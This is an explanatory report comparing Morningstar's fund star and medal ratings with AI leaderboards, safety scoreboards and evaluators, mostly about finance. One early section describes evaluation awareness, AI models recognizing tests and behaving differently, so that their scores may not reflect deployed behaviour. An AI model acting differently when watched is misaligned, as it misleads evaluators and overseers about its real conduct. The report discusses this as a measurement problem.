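# What independent fund ratings reveal about third-party AI model leaderboards

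## What fund ratings and AI leaderboards measure, and who pays for them

Fund ratings and AI leaderboards are public grades that organisations give to products they do not make. The best-known fund rating comes from Morningstar, a Chicago research company that has rated investment funds from one star to five since 1985. In the 2020s, websites began ranking AI models (the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants) by score, other groups began testing them for dangerous abilities, and nonprofits began giving their makers letter grades for safety. This report calls any such organisation a rater, whoever pays it, and any company that trains AI models a developer. Economists have had four decades to observe how fund ratings affect investors and fund companies. AI ratings are only a few years old, but some people already hope they will push developers to build safer models as well as guide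 buyers.

### Why anyone grades a mutual fund

A mutual fund pools money from many investors and puts it into stocks, bonds or other securities. Investors buy shares of the whole portfolio from the fund and sell them back to it, at a price that follows the value of the holdings. *Mutual Funds*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public guide, explains that the fund takes its costs out of that value, so investors pay them indirectly. Some funds copy a market index, which is cheap. Others employ a manager to pick investments, and their results depend heavily on the manager's skill. At the end of 2025, Americans could choose among 8,030 mutual funds, which held $31.4 trillion, according to the Investment Company Institute's *US-Registered Investment Companies* (2026).

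A fund buyer wants a good return after fees over the coming years, but can't know that return on the day of purchase. Past returns are available, but they reflect both skill and luck. Suppose that 1,000 managers have no skill, and that each has an even chance of beating the market in any given year. After five years, about 31 of them will have beaten it every year, and their records will look just like those of skilled managers. The Commission tells investors in its guide that past performance does not predict future returns. Even after owning a fund for a few years, an investor may not be able to tell whether its manager is skilled. Economists call a product a "credence good" if its quality stays hard to judge even after use. Dranove and Jin (2010) note in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economics of ratings, that demand for outside information is usually stronger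 for such goods.

Outside ratings are much older than Morningstar's star ratings for funds. John Moody issued bond ratings in 1909, and the forerunner of *Consumer Reports* was judging milk, soap and stockings by 1936. Funds were rated later because there had been few enough of them to check by hand. Phillips (2018), writing from inside Morningstar, recalls in *The Morningstar Rating for Funds* that this changed in the mid-1980s, when the number of US funds passed 1,000. Sales charges ran as high as 8.5% of the money invested, and new kinds of fees made costs harder to compare. The average investor also paid 0.8% a year for management and, according to Morningstar's *Our history*, knew little about what the fund held.

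Joe Mansueto, who had founded the company in his apartment in 1984, responded with the star rating, which grades a fund's past risk-adjusted return against similar funds. He borrowed from academics of the time the ideas that quarters and calendar years are too short for judging a fund, and that its risks and costs matter as well as its gains. He chose the three-year minimum history himself. Including risk and cost was shrewd because, as Phillips points out, they carry over from past to future better than performance does, since expensive funds rarely become cheap and cautious managers rarely become reckless.

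He calls the stars "a grade, not a prediction". But Morey (2000), in *The Morningstar Mutual Fund Star Ratings*, observed that many people used them as signals of future performance, although Morningstar made no such claim, and that fund companies advertised them because they believed the stars would draw new investors. A rating's predictive power is how well it forecasts later measurements of the quality it stands for, and a rating that is perfectly accurate about the past can have none.

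### Five kinds of AI rating

A buyer can try an AI model before buying it, but a trial on a dozen tasks reveals little about the model's other uses, which may range from writing legal letters to debugging software and advising patients. Dangerous behaviour is even harder to test for, because it may appear only when someone works hard to provoke it. Raters have approached the problem in five ways.

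Preference votes, composite indices and safety scoreboards usually appear as leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by score. Preference votes are the simplest. A visitor to Arena, a site that began as a research project at Berkeley, puts a question to two unnamed models and picks the better answer, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. Composite indices, such as the Intelligence Index from the firm Artificial Analysis, combine the results of many tests into one number. Safety scoreboards record how often a model gives harmful answers or fails to resist attempts to trick it. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has published safety grades of this kind.

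Report cards grade companies rather than models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gives developers letter grades for their safety practices. Evaluators are organisations that test models or review developers' safety claims, whether or not they publish a ranking. Some, including the UK government's AI Security Institute and the American nonprofit METR, see models before release or read documents that the public cannot.

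Any of these is hard to build well. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert opens *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), a review of the benchmarking business, by saying that the field knows much more clearly how to raise scores than how to create meaningful tests of the best models.

### Capability and safety in one number

Capability is what a model can do, while safety is how unlikely it is to cause harm. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the AI Security Institute's methods from when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Some of its tests measure whether a model could help with a cyberattack or with the misuse of chemistry and biology. Others measure how well the model's safeguards hold when people try to get round them. A high score on a hacking test may help sell a model, but it is also a safety concern, because the skill that finds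 a security hole for a system's owner can also find it for a thief.

A single score can mix capability and safety in ways that bias it in different directions. Where people vote for the answer they like best, a model that declines a dangerous request may lose to one that complies. On a test of harmful output, a weak model may look safe because it can't produce anything that works. A stronger model may do well on the same test because it recognizes trick questions, even though its developer did no new safety work and it could do more damage if its safeguards failed. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This can change how they behave, so their scores may reveal little about their behavior outside the test.

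Fund ratings have a milder version of this problem. A high return can come from good judgement or from a reckless bet that happened to pay off, so the star rating marks funds down for risk. This is possible because the same monthly figures show both risk and return. An AI model's potential to cause a catastrophe leaves no such record until something goes wrong, so testers have to look for it. The AI Security Institute conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out what a determined attacker would. At the time, it thought the science was too young for outside tests to certify any system as safe. Methods have advanced since, but testers can still prove only the presence of dangerous behaviour, because when they find none, they may not have looked hard enough.

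### Who pays the rater

Users, rated firms, advertisers, donors and governments can all fund ratings and leaderboards. Morningstar gets money from the first three. According to Morningstar's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), 96,791 people in the United States were paying for its research service for individual investors at the end of 2025, and its public website earned its revenue from advertising.

Rated fund companies also pay Morningstar, but for the right to advertise their star ratings rather than for the ratings themselves. Morningstar offers a licence for unlimited use of its ratings and charts in factsheets, websites and client proposals, and suggests that customers share their ratings upgrades on social media. Its guidelines for licence holders (2023) require fund companies to send in any advertisement that uses its data, so that it can check how they use it. Fund companies also buy Morningstar's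 data and software to research competitors and markets. Licences and subscriptions of all kinds made up 70.3% of Morningstar's revenue in 2025, but that figure includes products for banks, advisers and private-equity firms, so it does not measure revenue from the star ratings. No single customer accounted for as much as 3% of revenue.

Morningstar lists conflicts of interest among the risks to its business. It charges clients to use the ratings it gives their products, and it also runs mutual funds, which exposes it to the complaint that it is "both the referee and the player". In its credit-rating business, bond issuers pay to be rated, which is a more direct conflict. The history of fund recommendations, especially the Woodford affair in Britain, offers evidence on how much such conflicts matter. Morningstar awards its stars on a curve, which limits the damage because it cannot please every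 customer by giving more five-star ratings. Leaderboards have the same limit, since only one model can be first, but letter grades and pass marks do not.

On the AI side, Artificial Analysis sells research subscriptions to businesses that use models, and Arena sells testing services to the developers it ranks. Donors support METR and the Future of Life Institute, and British taxpayers support the AI Security Institute. Little of the money comes from advertising. Fund ratings, by contrast, have plenty of advertising and hardly any donors, and the government mostly sets the rules and explains the product. The Securities and Exchange Commission's guide directs readers to a calculator for comparing fees but does not rank funds.

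Theory only partly supports the idea that users should pay for ratings instead of the rated firms. A rater paid by sellers has a reason to be generous, as Dranove and Jin explain, and sellers can shop around. But they also cite a result by Skreta and Veldkamp that published grades come out too high when sellers choose which ones to disclose, even if every rater is unbiased. The same selection effect applies to private variants, which are unreleased versions of a model that a developer tries on a leaderboard before deciding what to publish. If a developer tries ten variants and the scores are noisy, the highest score will usually overstate that variant's ability.

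Having buyers pay also has drawbacks. In the model of Stahl and Strausz (2017), buyers want an inspection most when they are most unsure, so a profit-seeking rater sets its price to keep the market opaque. When sellers pay, the rater earns larger profits and gains from transparency. Buyers can also learn a rating without paying for it. Dranove and Jin give the example of a diner who sees a long queue outside a well-reviewed restaurant and so has no need to buy the guidebook. Publicly funded raters have no motive to flatter, but they also have no motive to inspect thoroughly. Dranove and Jin report that US nuclear inspectors differed considerably in how likely they were to catch violations, and that detection rose sharply after the Three Mile Island accident.

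### Four links from a grade to a better product

A rating improves what it rates only if it tracks real quality, users act on it, the rated firm responds, and the response improves the quality itself. If each of these four conditions had an independent 70% chance of holding, all four would hold about 24% of the time, so someone can be fairly optimistic about each one and still doubt that the rating will improve quality.

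When the chain does hold, the rating leads the firm to change what it makes, not only how it reports or presents it. Phillips argues that star ratings press fund managers to take the long view, cut costs and avoid wild risks, much as grades motivate pupils. He thinks this may be the stars' greatest benefit. But his company sells the ratings, and he argues from incentives without measuring what managers did. The other evidence Dranove and Jin collect, mostly from schools and hospitals, is so mixed that they see no consensus on whether the benefits of published ratings outweigh the drawbacks.

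**The rating tracks quality.** This link can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. US public schools typically have fewer than 100 pupils in a grade, and in one study the margin of error around a school's average test score was as wide as the gap between schools at the 25th and 75th percentiles. For funds, one test of the link is whether the stars forecast returns. Another is the Woodford case, which raises the question of what happens to a recommendation when the recommender earns money from the fund. For AI, researchers test the link by comparing models' scores on the composite indices with their performance on real work. The safety leaderboards are a harder test because the quality they try to measure is the absence of harm.

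**Users act on ratings.** For funds, the evidence is fund flow, the money investors add minus the money they withdraw, usually as a share of the fund's assets. Morey cites a newspaper study in which 97% of the money going into one large class of stock funds in early and mid-1995 went to funds with four or five stars. Those funds also had good returns, which investors could see for themselves, so the figure doesn't by itself show that the stars attracted the money. Morningstar's change to its formula in June 2002 helps separate the effect of stars from that of returns, because it altered many funds' stars while the funds stayed the same. The AI equivalent is whether customers choose models by their index scores.

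People can act on a rating without buying something else. Dranove and Jin report that violations fell by 30 to 44% after a change in the law required large water suppliers in Massachusetts to mail contamination reports to their customers. Few households can switch to another water company, so the pressure presumably came from complaints, embarrassment or officials. For AI safety, this kind of pressure may matter more than lost sales, because the person a model harms is often not the person who chose it.

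Publicity alone may not be enough to make a firm respond. A study of 42 US states found that laws holding schools to account raised test scores, but that publishing school report cards had no effect by itself. Report cards on AI companies also depend on the companies responding, as do evaluators with inside access, who may find a serious problem but have no power to make the developer act on it.

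Publishing ratings can improve quality. When Los Angeles County made restaurants post hygiene grades, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%, largely because restaurant and home kitchens got cleaner. But when New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, hospitals became more selective about whom they operated on, and the sickest patients fared worse. This is an example of gaming, which means raising a rating without a matching improvement in the quality it is meant to measure. Fund companies can game their ratings in several ways, and private testing on Arena raises the suspicion that AI developers game its leaderboard too.

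Morningstar's sustainability globes grade a fund's holdings from one to five on environmental, social and governance factors. They provide evidence on the second and later links in the chain. They are also the closest thing in finance to a safety grade, because they rate a fund on something other than its returns. A manager can raise the grade by replacing one company's shares with another's, even if neither company pollutes less.

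## Morningstar's star rating and what it predicts

Morningstar recalculates the stars every month from past returns alone, so no analyst's opinion can change them. A fund needs at least 36 consecutive months of returns to be rated. Morningstar compares it only with funds in the same category, which hold similar investments, such as shares in large US companies or high-yield bonds. Morningstar explains in its 2023 methodology that bonds can beat shares for years for reasons unrelated to any manager's skill, so a rating that mixed the two would partly measure market performance.

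### From monthly returns to stars

Morningstar starts with the fund's return each month, after running costs. It then removes what the investor could have earned without risk, which for dollar funds is the rate on three-month US Treasury bills. If a fund returned 2% in a month when bills returned 0.4%, its excess return was 1.02 ÷ 1.004 − 1, or about 1.59%.

The next step is to adjust for risk. Academics often divide a fund's average excess return by its volatility, which gives a figure called the Sharpe ratio. Morningstar avoids it because it gives odd results in bad markets: if two funds have the same average loss, the one with wilder swings gets the better score. Instead, Morningstar works out what steady return would satisfy a cautious investor as much as the fund's actual, uneven returns. Its formula is:

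risk-adjusted return = (average of (1 + ER)⁻²)⁻⁶ − 1

ER is the excess return in a month, written as a decimal, and the average covers every month in the period. The −2 comes from a risk-aversion parameter, which Morningstar sets at 2 because its analysts concluded that 2 fits the risk tolerance of typical retail investors. The negative power makes a 3% loss move the average more than a 3% gain does. The −6 undoes the −2 and converts the monthly figure to a yearly one. If the parameter were zero, the result would be the ordinary compound return.

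Two hypothetical funds, Steady and Bumpy, both average an excess return of 1% a month. Steady's excess return is exactly 1% every month, while Bumpy's alternates between 5% and −3%.

| | Steady | Bumpy |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly excess return | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Compound return over a year | 12.7% | 11.6% |
| Risk-adjusted return over a year | 12.7% | 9.5% |

Bumpy's good months enter the average as 1.05⁻², or 0.90703, and its bad months as 0.97⁻², or 1.06281. The average is 0.98492, and raising that to the power −6 gives 1.095, a return of 9.5%. Bumpy therefore scores about three points below Steady. One of those points comes from compounding, since each loss leaves less money to grow, and the other two are the penalty for risk.

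Real funds in the same category tend to carry similar risks, so the penalty often changes their order very little. In both examples in Morningstar's guide to the calculation, a fund's rank on risk-adjusted return is within two percentiles of its rank on plain return. But risk can still lower a fund's rating. According to Arnott (2026) in *Ask the Analyst*, Primecap Odyssey Stock had only three stars overall, despite above-average returns over three and five years, because its risk of losses was relatively high.

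Morningstar ranks the funds in a category, then gives five stars to the top 10%, four to the next 22.5%, three to the middle 35%, two to the next 22.5% and one to the bottom 10%. Because these shares are fixed, a fund can lose money and still get five stars if the other funds in its category lost more, and some funds will get one star even if every fund in the category is excellent.

Morningstar does this separately for the past three, five and ten years. For a fund with a ten-year record, the overall rating is a weighted average of its ten-year stars (50%), five-year stars (30%) and three-year stars (20%), rounded to a whole number. For a fund with between five and ten years of returns, the five-year stars count for 60% and the three-year stars for 40%. A younger fund has only its three-year stars. The latest three years have the most influence on a ten-year fund's overall rating, even though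 the ten-year stars have the largest weight, because all three periods include those years. If each weight is spread evenly over the months in its period, the latest three years carry about 53% of the total and the oldest five years 25%.

### What happened after funds earned their stars

Christopher Blake and Matthew Morey published an early test of Morningstar's star rating in 2000. They took 635 diversified US stock funds available to investors in January 1993 and measured their Sharpe ratios over the next one, three and five years. When a fund closed or merged, they filled in its missing months with the average of similar funds, so that these funds stayed in the data. Blake, who taught finance at Fordham University, said in an article from the university that Morningstar was good at predicting "the turkeys" but not the winners. Morey reports that funds with one or two stars did significantly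 worse, but that the differences between funds with three, four and five stars were too small to distinguish from chance.

The 1993 sample had only seven one-star funds and 89 two-star funds, so it alone would be weak evidence about bad funds. But Blake and Morey found a similar pattern in other samples and across different fund styles and holding periods. They also created an alternative rating by ranking the 635 funds on their Sharpe ratios for 1990 to 1992 and assigning the same number of each star rating as Morningstar had. It predicted performance poorly, and its three-star funds later beat its four- and five-star funds at all three horizons. Morningstar's more elaborate formula probably captured information in past returns that the simple ranking missed.

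Morey later ran a similar test with a colleague, Gottesman, on the formula Morningstar adopted in June 2002, which introduced today's narrower categories. They followed stock funds for three years from that month. This time performance mostly rose with each extra star, even at the top. Morey said in Kiplinger's *What Do Morningstar's Stars Really Tell Us?* that he had not expected this, and that the old method had been flawed. The new formula may well be better, but all the funds were tracked from the same month, so market conditions in those three years could also explain part of the result.

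Morningstar's 2016 study covered many more starting dates. It used ratings from January 2003 to December 2015 for funds around the world, including those that later closed, and by the end it covered more than 43,000 funds. Morningstar ran two tests. In the first, it related each month's fund returns to earlier star ratings, after adjusting for fees and exposure to known risks, such as a tilt toward small companies. In the second, it grouped funds by stars and tracked each group's average return over periods of up to five years, without adjusting for fees or risk. The table shows how far five-star funds beat one-star funds, in percentage points a year.

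| Type of fund | One month ahead, allowing for fees and risk | Three years ahead, with no allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| Bonds | 1.09 | 0.35 |
| Mixed | 1.75 | 0.59 |
| Alternatives | 0.48 | 0.17 |

Five-star funds did better in every comparison, but the larger gaps assume that an investor re-sorts the whole portfolio every month, which hardly anyone does. Over three years, five-star stock funds would have earned an investor 27.74% in total, against 25.78% for one-star funds, a difference of about $65 a year on $10,000. Averaged across holding periods, Morningstar put the gap at only about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Five-star funds were also more likely to survive, which spares their owners the trouble and cost of switching.

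Morningstar wrote that its first test "strongly supports" the idea that more stars mean higher returns. The detailed results support this for bond and mixed funds, but less strongly for stock funds. Five-star stock funds earned 0.05 points a month more than three-star funds, and one-star funds earned 0.04 points less, but neither difference reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The only difference that did was the lower return of two-star funds.

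### Luck, fees and the fall from five stars

"The Morningstar Mirage", an October 2017 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, followed funds for years after they received their stars. On average, only 14% of five-star funds performed at a five-star level over the next ten years. Five-star funds later averaged no better than three stars, while the average rating of one-star funds rose.

Don Phillips, then Morningstar's head of fund research, replied that the newspaper had misread its own figures. In *The Wall Street Journal's statistical fog*, Phillips (2017) pointed out that a fund picked at random would have had a 10% chance of earning five stars, since only 10% of funds get them. Picking from the five-star list raised the chance to 14%, an improvement of 40%. The five rating groups also finished in the right order ten years later, which he saw as a considerable achievement. Some of the top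 places had gone to funds that did not exist when the ratings came out.

Phillips is right about the comparison with chance, but the figures still imply a weak forecast. Suppose, as a simplification, that funds' standings follow a bell curve in both decades. A repeat rate of 14% then implies a correlation of only about 0.12 between a fund's past and later standing, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 a perfect one. The typical five-star fund would end up at around the 58th percentile and the typical one-star fund at around the 42nd, both of which earn three stars.

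This is reversion to the mean. Some of the funds in the top tenth got there by luck, like the unskilled managers who beat the market five years running. There is no reason to expect their luck to last, so the group's average falls back toward that of all funds. Any ranking that picks the top of a noisy field has this problem, including AI leaderboards. Phillips gave two other explanations. One is that five-star funds can't rise to six, so their average rating can only fall, though this doesn't explain why it fell all the way to three. The better one is that rivals copy good ideas and fund companies fire bad managers, so competition moves both the best and the worst funds toward the average.

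None of this explains why Blake and Morey found low ratings more reliable than high ones. Luck and competition should lift the worst funds about as much as they pull down the best. Fees are a likely reason, since they come out of the fund every year regardless of the market. A fund can charge two percentage points more than its rivals, but it can't charge two points less if they charge under 1%. High fees can therefore keep a fund near the bottom, while low fees give only a modest lift. The asymmetry may also have come partly from Morningstar's old formula. In the company's 2016 figures for stock funds, the five-star advantage and the one-star disadvantage were about the same size.

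How much of the stars' forecasting power comes from fees depends on how long the investor holds the fund. Fees can't explain the gaps that Morningstar's researchers found one month ahead, because they had already allowed for fees. They compared those gaps to momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning. But momentum fades, and they believed the gap persisted over longer periods because highly rated funds tend to charge low fees, and the savings add up. They did not directly measure how much fees contributed. Their explanation is at least plausible, since a fee difference of half a point a year would account for most of the 0.64-point gap among stock funds.

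An investor could therefore get much of the long-run benefit of the stars by looking at the expense ratio, the share of a fund's assets spent on running costs each year. Morningstar (2026) sorted actively managed funds by cost within their categories and compared them with index-tracking funds over the ten years to the end of 2025. It found that 31% of the cheapest fifth beat the average index-tracking fund in their category, compared with 17% of the most expensive fifth. The cheapest funds were thus about 1.8 times as likely to beat that average, though more than two-thirds of them still didn't. The *Journal*'s five-star funds were 1.4 times as likely as a random fund to repeat, but the two ratios measure different kinds of success, so comparing them doesn't show which predictor is better. A practical advantage of using cost is that investors know it in advance.

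The 2016 study also found no statistically significant link between a stock fund's expenses and its return in the following month, but a one-month test is a poor way to detect a cost that builds up over years. A fee of one percentage point a year takes only about 0.08 points out of a month's return, and the margin of error was wide enough to include both that effect and no effect at all.

Morningstar's broader defence is still that the stars are a grade, not a prediction. Its researchers added in the 2016 study that no university would promise its A students better careers than its B students, and Arnott still described the stars as "backward-looking" in November 2026. This describes the formula fairly, since it contains no estimate of the future. But Phillips also defended the stars in 2017 by arguing that they improve an investor's odds. A buyer who chooses a fund by its stars relies on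 them to predict performance, even if their designer didn't intend that use.

### Medals that are supposed to look ahead

In 2011, Morningstar launched an explicit forecast called the Analyst Rating, which it now calls the Medalist Rating. The grades are Gold, Silver, Bronze, Neutral and Negative. In the original version, analysts judged a fund's investment process, past performance, people, parent company and price, and a committee oversaw their ratings.

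The economists Will Armstrong, Egemen Genc and Marno Verbeek tested the new ratings in "Going for Gold", a January 2014 paper. According to CXO Advisory, which summarises investment research, they examined both raw returns and returns adjusted for four common influences, including the overall market and the size of the companies held. Any result was provisional, because the ratings were little more than two years old and Morningstar meant them to hold over a full market cycle of at least five years.

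Morningstar (2017) compared the analyst ratings of roughly 1,900 to 2,700 funds between December 2011 and April 2017 with their returns through October 2017, using the same two kinds of test as in its study of the stars. Among stock funds, after allowing for fees and risk, Gold funds did significantly better than Neutral ones and Negative funds did significantly worse. Silver and Bronze funds also did better than Neutral ones, but by too little to rule out chance. The Gold and Silver ratings worked well for funds that mix stocks and bonds. Among bond funds, results followed no clear order by rating. ThinkAdvisor's *Morningstar Finds Its Analyst Ratings Can Predict Future Performance* (2017) reported that bond funds rated Negative had the best results over one year and five years.

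Jeffrey Ptak, who led the study, acknowledged its disappointing results in Morningstar Magazine (2018). Negative funds, in which the analysts had the least confidence, had on average beaten their benchmarks after an adjustment for market risk. Bronze funds had not, and had done about as well as Neutral ones. Ptak (2018) concluded that Morningstar needed to separate its grades better, and noted that the ratings had yet to go through a full market cycle. The *Journal*'s figures are similar. The analysts ranked the medals in the right order, but over five years Gold funds went on to earn an average of 3.4 stars, barely more than the 3.3 for Silver funds, while Bronze funds earned 3.0.

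Later results were somewhat better. Ptak (2022) reported in *Letter from the Board* that Morningstar's fund ratings had sorted funds well "on balance", and that higher-rated funds were more likely to survive and outperform. In its most recent account of the evidence, Morningstar again finds that funds with better medals did better on average than funds with worse ones. But it also finds that highly rated funds did not, on average, beat the indexes it had assigned to them. The medals are some help in choosing a manager, but they give investors much less reason to prefer a manager to a cheap index fund.

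In April 2026, according to its announcement, Morningstar began basing its medals on how funds compare with the average fund in their category instead of a benchmark index. The average fund is usually easier to beat, because it has to pay fees and an index does not. The new comparison also fits the evidence better, since Morningstar's analysts have been better at ranking funds than at finding ones that beat an index. But an investor who takes Gold to mean "likely to beat the market" is now reading too much into it.

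Under the new method, fees make up 30% of an actively managed fund's total score, people and process 31.5% each, and the parent company 7% (Morningstar, 2026). Morningstar scores fees from −2.5 for the most expensive in the category to +2.5 for the cheapest, and the other three from −2 to +2. A total above 1.2 earns Gold, above 0.8 Silver and above 0.5 Bronze. A total of −0.5 or lower is Negative, and anything between that and Bronze is Neutral. Past performance has no score of its own, though analysts consider it when they judge people and process.

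A fund with above-average people and process (+1 each) and an average parent company (0) gets 0.63 from those scores. If only 10% of funds in its category are cheaper, its price score is +2, which adds 0.60 and brings the total to 1.23, just enough for Gold. With the same managers but a middling fee, the fund would get Bronze, and if 90% of its rivals were cheaper, it would get Neutral. For index-tracking funds, price counts for 40%.

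Morningstar's analysts do not cover every fund, so an algorithm scores the people, process or parent company when an analyst has not. Morningstar gives each star rating to a fixed share of funds, but it awards medals using the same fixed thresholds in every category. It plans to review these thresholds at least once a year, but they do not cap the number of Gold funds. In most of the world, fund companies can't pay to be rated, but in June 2026 Morningstar began offering medal ratings for a fee in Australia and New Zealand. It labels these paid ratings, says that the fee does not depend on the result, and keeps its researchers apart from its sales staff. But it does not limit the share of funds that can earn each medal, as it does with stars.

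A change of method can also change many funds' medals while the funds stay the same. Roth reports in *Digging Into Morningstar's Medalist Ratings Shift* that 41% of Bronze funds were due for a downgrade when Morningstar revised the rating in 2024. Among actively managed funds of all grades, 23% went down and 2% went up. The 2026 revision left most ratings unchanged, but Morningstar expected it to produce more Gold and Silver funds and fewer in every other grade. Fund companies have reason to care about these changes because Morningstar found that active funds promoted to a medal grew by 39% over the next two years.

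## The June 2002 change in Morningstar's formula and where the money went

Good returns may explain much of the growth of newly promoted funds. Morningstar created a cleaner test of the ratings' own effect at the end of June 2002, when it changed which funds it compared with each other to award stars. About 11% of US stock funds gained or lost stars in a typical month, but 54% did that month, according to Ben-David, Li and colleagues in *What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?* (2019).

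### From four groups to 48

Until June 2002, Morningstar ranked funds within four groups: US stocks, international stocks, taxable bonds and municipal bonds. That month it switched to 48 groups, according to Reuter and Zitzewitz's *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?* (2015). Most US stock funds now belonged to one of nine categories, which combine the size of the companies a fund holds (small, medium or large) with the kind of shares it prefers. Value funds buy shares that look cheap, growth funds buy companies with room to expand, and blend funds mix the two. Each combination, such as small value, is called a style. Morningstar still gave each number of stars to the same percentage of funds, but now did so within each style.

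Under the old rule, funds of the same style gained and lost stars together. After the dot-com crash, managers of large-growth funds complained that their funds had lost stars because of their style's returns, which they couldn't control. Don Phillips of Morningstar told the *New York Times* that two years earlier "every growth fund looked wonderful", and that now none did.

Suppose there are only 80 stock funds, 40 in small value and 40 in large growth, and small value has performed better over the past few years. For simplicity, we rank the funds by return and ignore risk.

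| Fund | Style | Yearly return | Rank among all 80 | Old stars | Rank among 40 in its style | New stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small value | 9% | 22nd | 4 | 20th | 3 |
| B | Large growth | 6% | 33rd | 3 | 3rd | 5 |
| C | Small value | 2% | 53rd | 3 | 38th | 1 |
| D | Large growth | 1% | 59th | 2 | 20th | 3 |

All four ratings change, even though the funds' returns are the same. Fund A is an ordinary small-value fund that had four stars because its style was in favour. Fund B had only three, although it beat nearly every other large-growth fund. After the change, B has two more stars than A, even though A has the higher return. The stars used to show which funds had made the most money, and now show which managers did best with the kind of shares they were hired to buy.

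### Money stopped chasing styles

Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Ratings-Driven Demand and Systematic Price Fluctuations*, traced the effects of the change on fund flows and then on the prices of the stocks that funds held. They used monthly records of 3,305 US stock funds from 1991 to 2018. Their argument depends on investors having followed the stars about as closely after the reform as before it, and they did. Among funds with the same returns over the past three years, each extra star went with an additional monthly inflow of 0.37% of assets before June 2002 and 0.48% after. So if some styles suddenly attracted less money, the likely reason is that funds in those styles had lost stars.

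Each month, the economists ranked the nine styles by how much their average star rating had risen over the past year, giving recent months more weight. They followed the most upgraded and most downgraded styles for three years. The table gives the most upgraded style's lead over the most downgraded in percentage points a month, with flows measured as a share of fund assets.

| Months later | Flow, before reform | Flow, after reform | Return, before reform | Return, after reform |
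|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 1.14 | 0.09 | 0.76 | −0.07 |
| 7–12 | 0.92 | −0.09 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| 13–24 | 0.38 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| 25–36 | −0.25 | −0.02 | −0.58 | 0.04 |

Before the reform, flows into the upgraded style exceeded flows into the downgraded style by a total of about 12% of assets over the first year. The upgraded style's stocks outperformed the downgraded style's by about seven percentage points that year, then trailed them by about seven in the third. After the reform, both patterns nearly disappeared.

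A fund that receives new money usually buys more of the stocks it already owns. When investors pour money into small-value funds, those funds all bid for the same stocks and push up their prices. Nothing about the companies has improved, so the rise doesn't last. The economists estimated that when inflows led funds to add 1% to their holdings of a stock, its price rose by about 0.6% that month and lost the whole gain over the next year or two. Before the reform, the effect was also stronger among the stocks that funds owned most heavily, as expected if fund purchases were the cause.

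The reversal may help explain why high ratings predicted so little in Blake and Morey's study of the old formula. Some funds had earned their fourth or fifth star because their investment style had done well, and part of that style's gains reversed in later years.

Much else changed between 1991 and 2018, so the economists also looked at 2002 on its own. Using figures from December 2001, they worked out that small value would lose the most of any style under the new rule and large growth would gain the most. In the six months before the switch, small-value funds took in about 23% more, relative to their assets, than large-growth funds. After the switch, the gap stopped widening. Small-value returns went from 2.6 points a month above the average style to 0.5 below, while large-growth returns went from 1.9 points below to 0.3 above.

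Hot styles eventually cool off, so the economists repeated the analysis for every other year in their data and found no similar break. They also found no sudden change in June 2002 in company profits, short selling, or what hedge funds, banks and pension funds were buying. Two big changes to trading on the New York Stock Exchange came in 2001 and 2003, so they don't explain a break in June 2002. Coincidence is still hard to rule out completely because this was a single event affecting nine styles. But it is less likely because the same pattern appears when stocks of similar size and valuation are compared by the ratings of the funds that owned them.

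From the 2002 figures, the economists calculated that buying 1% of a style's total market value raised its price by about 5.3%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that fund flows caused the entire gap in returns between styles, and the true effect could well be smaller.

### A feedback loop and the fall in momentum profits

The old formula created a loop. When a style did well, its funds gained stars, the stars brought in money, and the funds' purchases pushed the style's stocks up further. In a later paper, *Discontinued Positive Feedback Trading and the Decline of Return Predictability* (2023), the same four economists asked whether breaking this loop had weakened momentum in the stock market as a whole.

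Many strategies for picking US stocks became less profitable around this time, so a fall in momentum profits alone would be weak evidence that the reform had an effect. The economists compared momentum strategies with the others. In their most cautious estimate, monthly profits fell by 0.239 percentage points more for momentum strategies than for the others, or nearly three points a year. Momentum profits had no such decline in other countries, whose stock markets the reform did not affect.

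Past winners among US stock funds also became less likely to keep winning. The economists found no significant change of this kind among stock funds abroad or among US funds that held other assets. Some of what looked like managers' skill before 2002 probably came from other investors putting money into the same style.

The claim about momentum is less certain than the one about flows, because it requires that star ratings move flows, that flows move prices, and that both effects be large enough to show up in the whole market. The comparison with other countries rules out a worldwide decline, but not some other American change that happened to affect momentum most.

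### Were investors following the stars or the returns?

Morningstar used to play down its influence. Phillips said in Financial Planning's *Oh, Those Stars in Your Eyes* that the link between stars and flows was "more of a correlation than a causation". He argued that funds earn stars for long-term performance, low cost and moderate risk, and that investors who care about those things would choose the same funds anyway.

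He was responding to Del Guercio and Tkac (2001), who had followed 3,388 US stock funds from November 1996 to October 1999. They estimated each fund's normal flows, then measured how far actual flows differed after a rating event, such as the first rating a fund receives once it has 36 months of returns. A first rating of five stars brought in an extra $26 million over six months, 53% more than expected. First ratings of three or four stars made little difference, but a fund that rose from four stars to five gained an extra $44 million, or 35%.

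The date of a fund's first rating is useful to researchers because it depends on when the fund opened, so the fund company can't delay it until a good month. *Star Power* (Del Guercio and Tkac, 2008), the published version of the study, covered more than 10,000 rating changes and concluded that the change in stars, rather than in the underlying performance, drove the flows. The study's weak point is its estimate of normal flows. If that estimate understates how strongly investors respond to excellent returns, some of that response will look like an effect of the fifth star.

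To get around this, Reuter and Zitzewitz compared funds on either side of a rating cutoff. A young fund at the 90th percentile of its category gets five stars, and one at the 89th gets four, though their records are almost the same. Older funds allow even closer comparisons. A fund at the 89th percentile over three years and the 90th over five gets five stars overall, while a fund with those percentiles reversed gets four, because the longer period carries more weight.

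The data covered nearly every US mutual fund between December 1996 and August 2009. Among funds within five percentiles of a cutoff, those just above it received 0.43 percentage points more in net flows the following month than those just below. There was no clear jump in the month before the new rating could take effect. The difference was largest at the cutoff between four and five stars.

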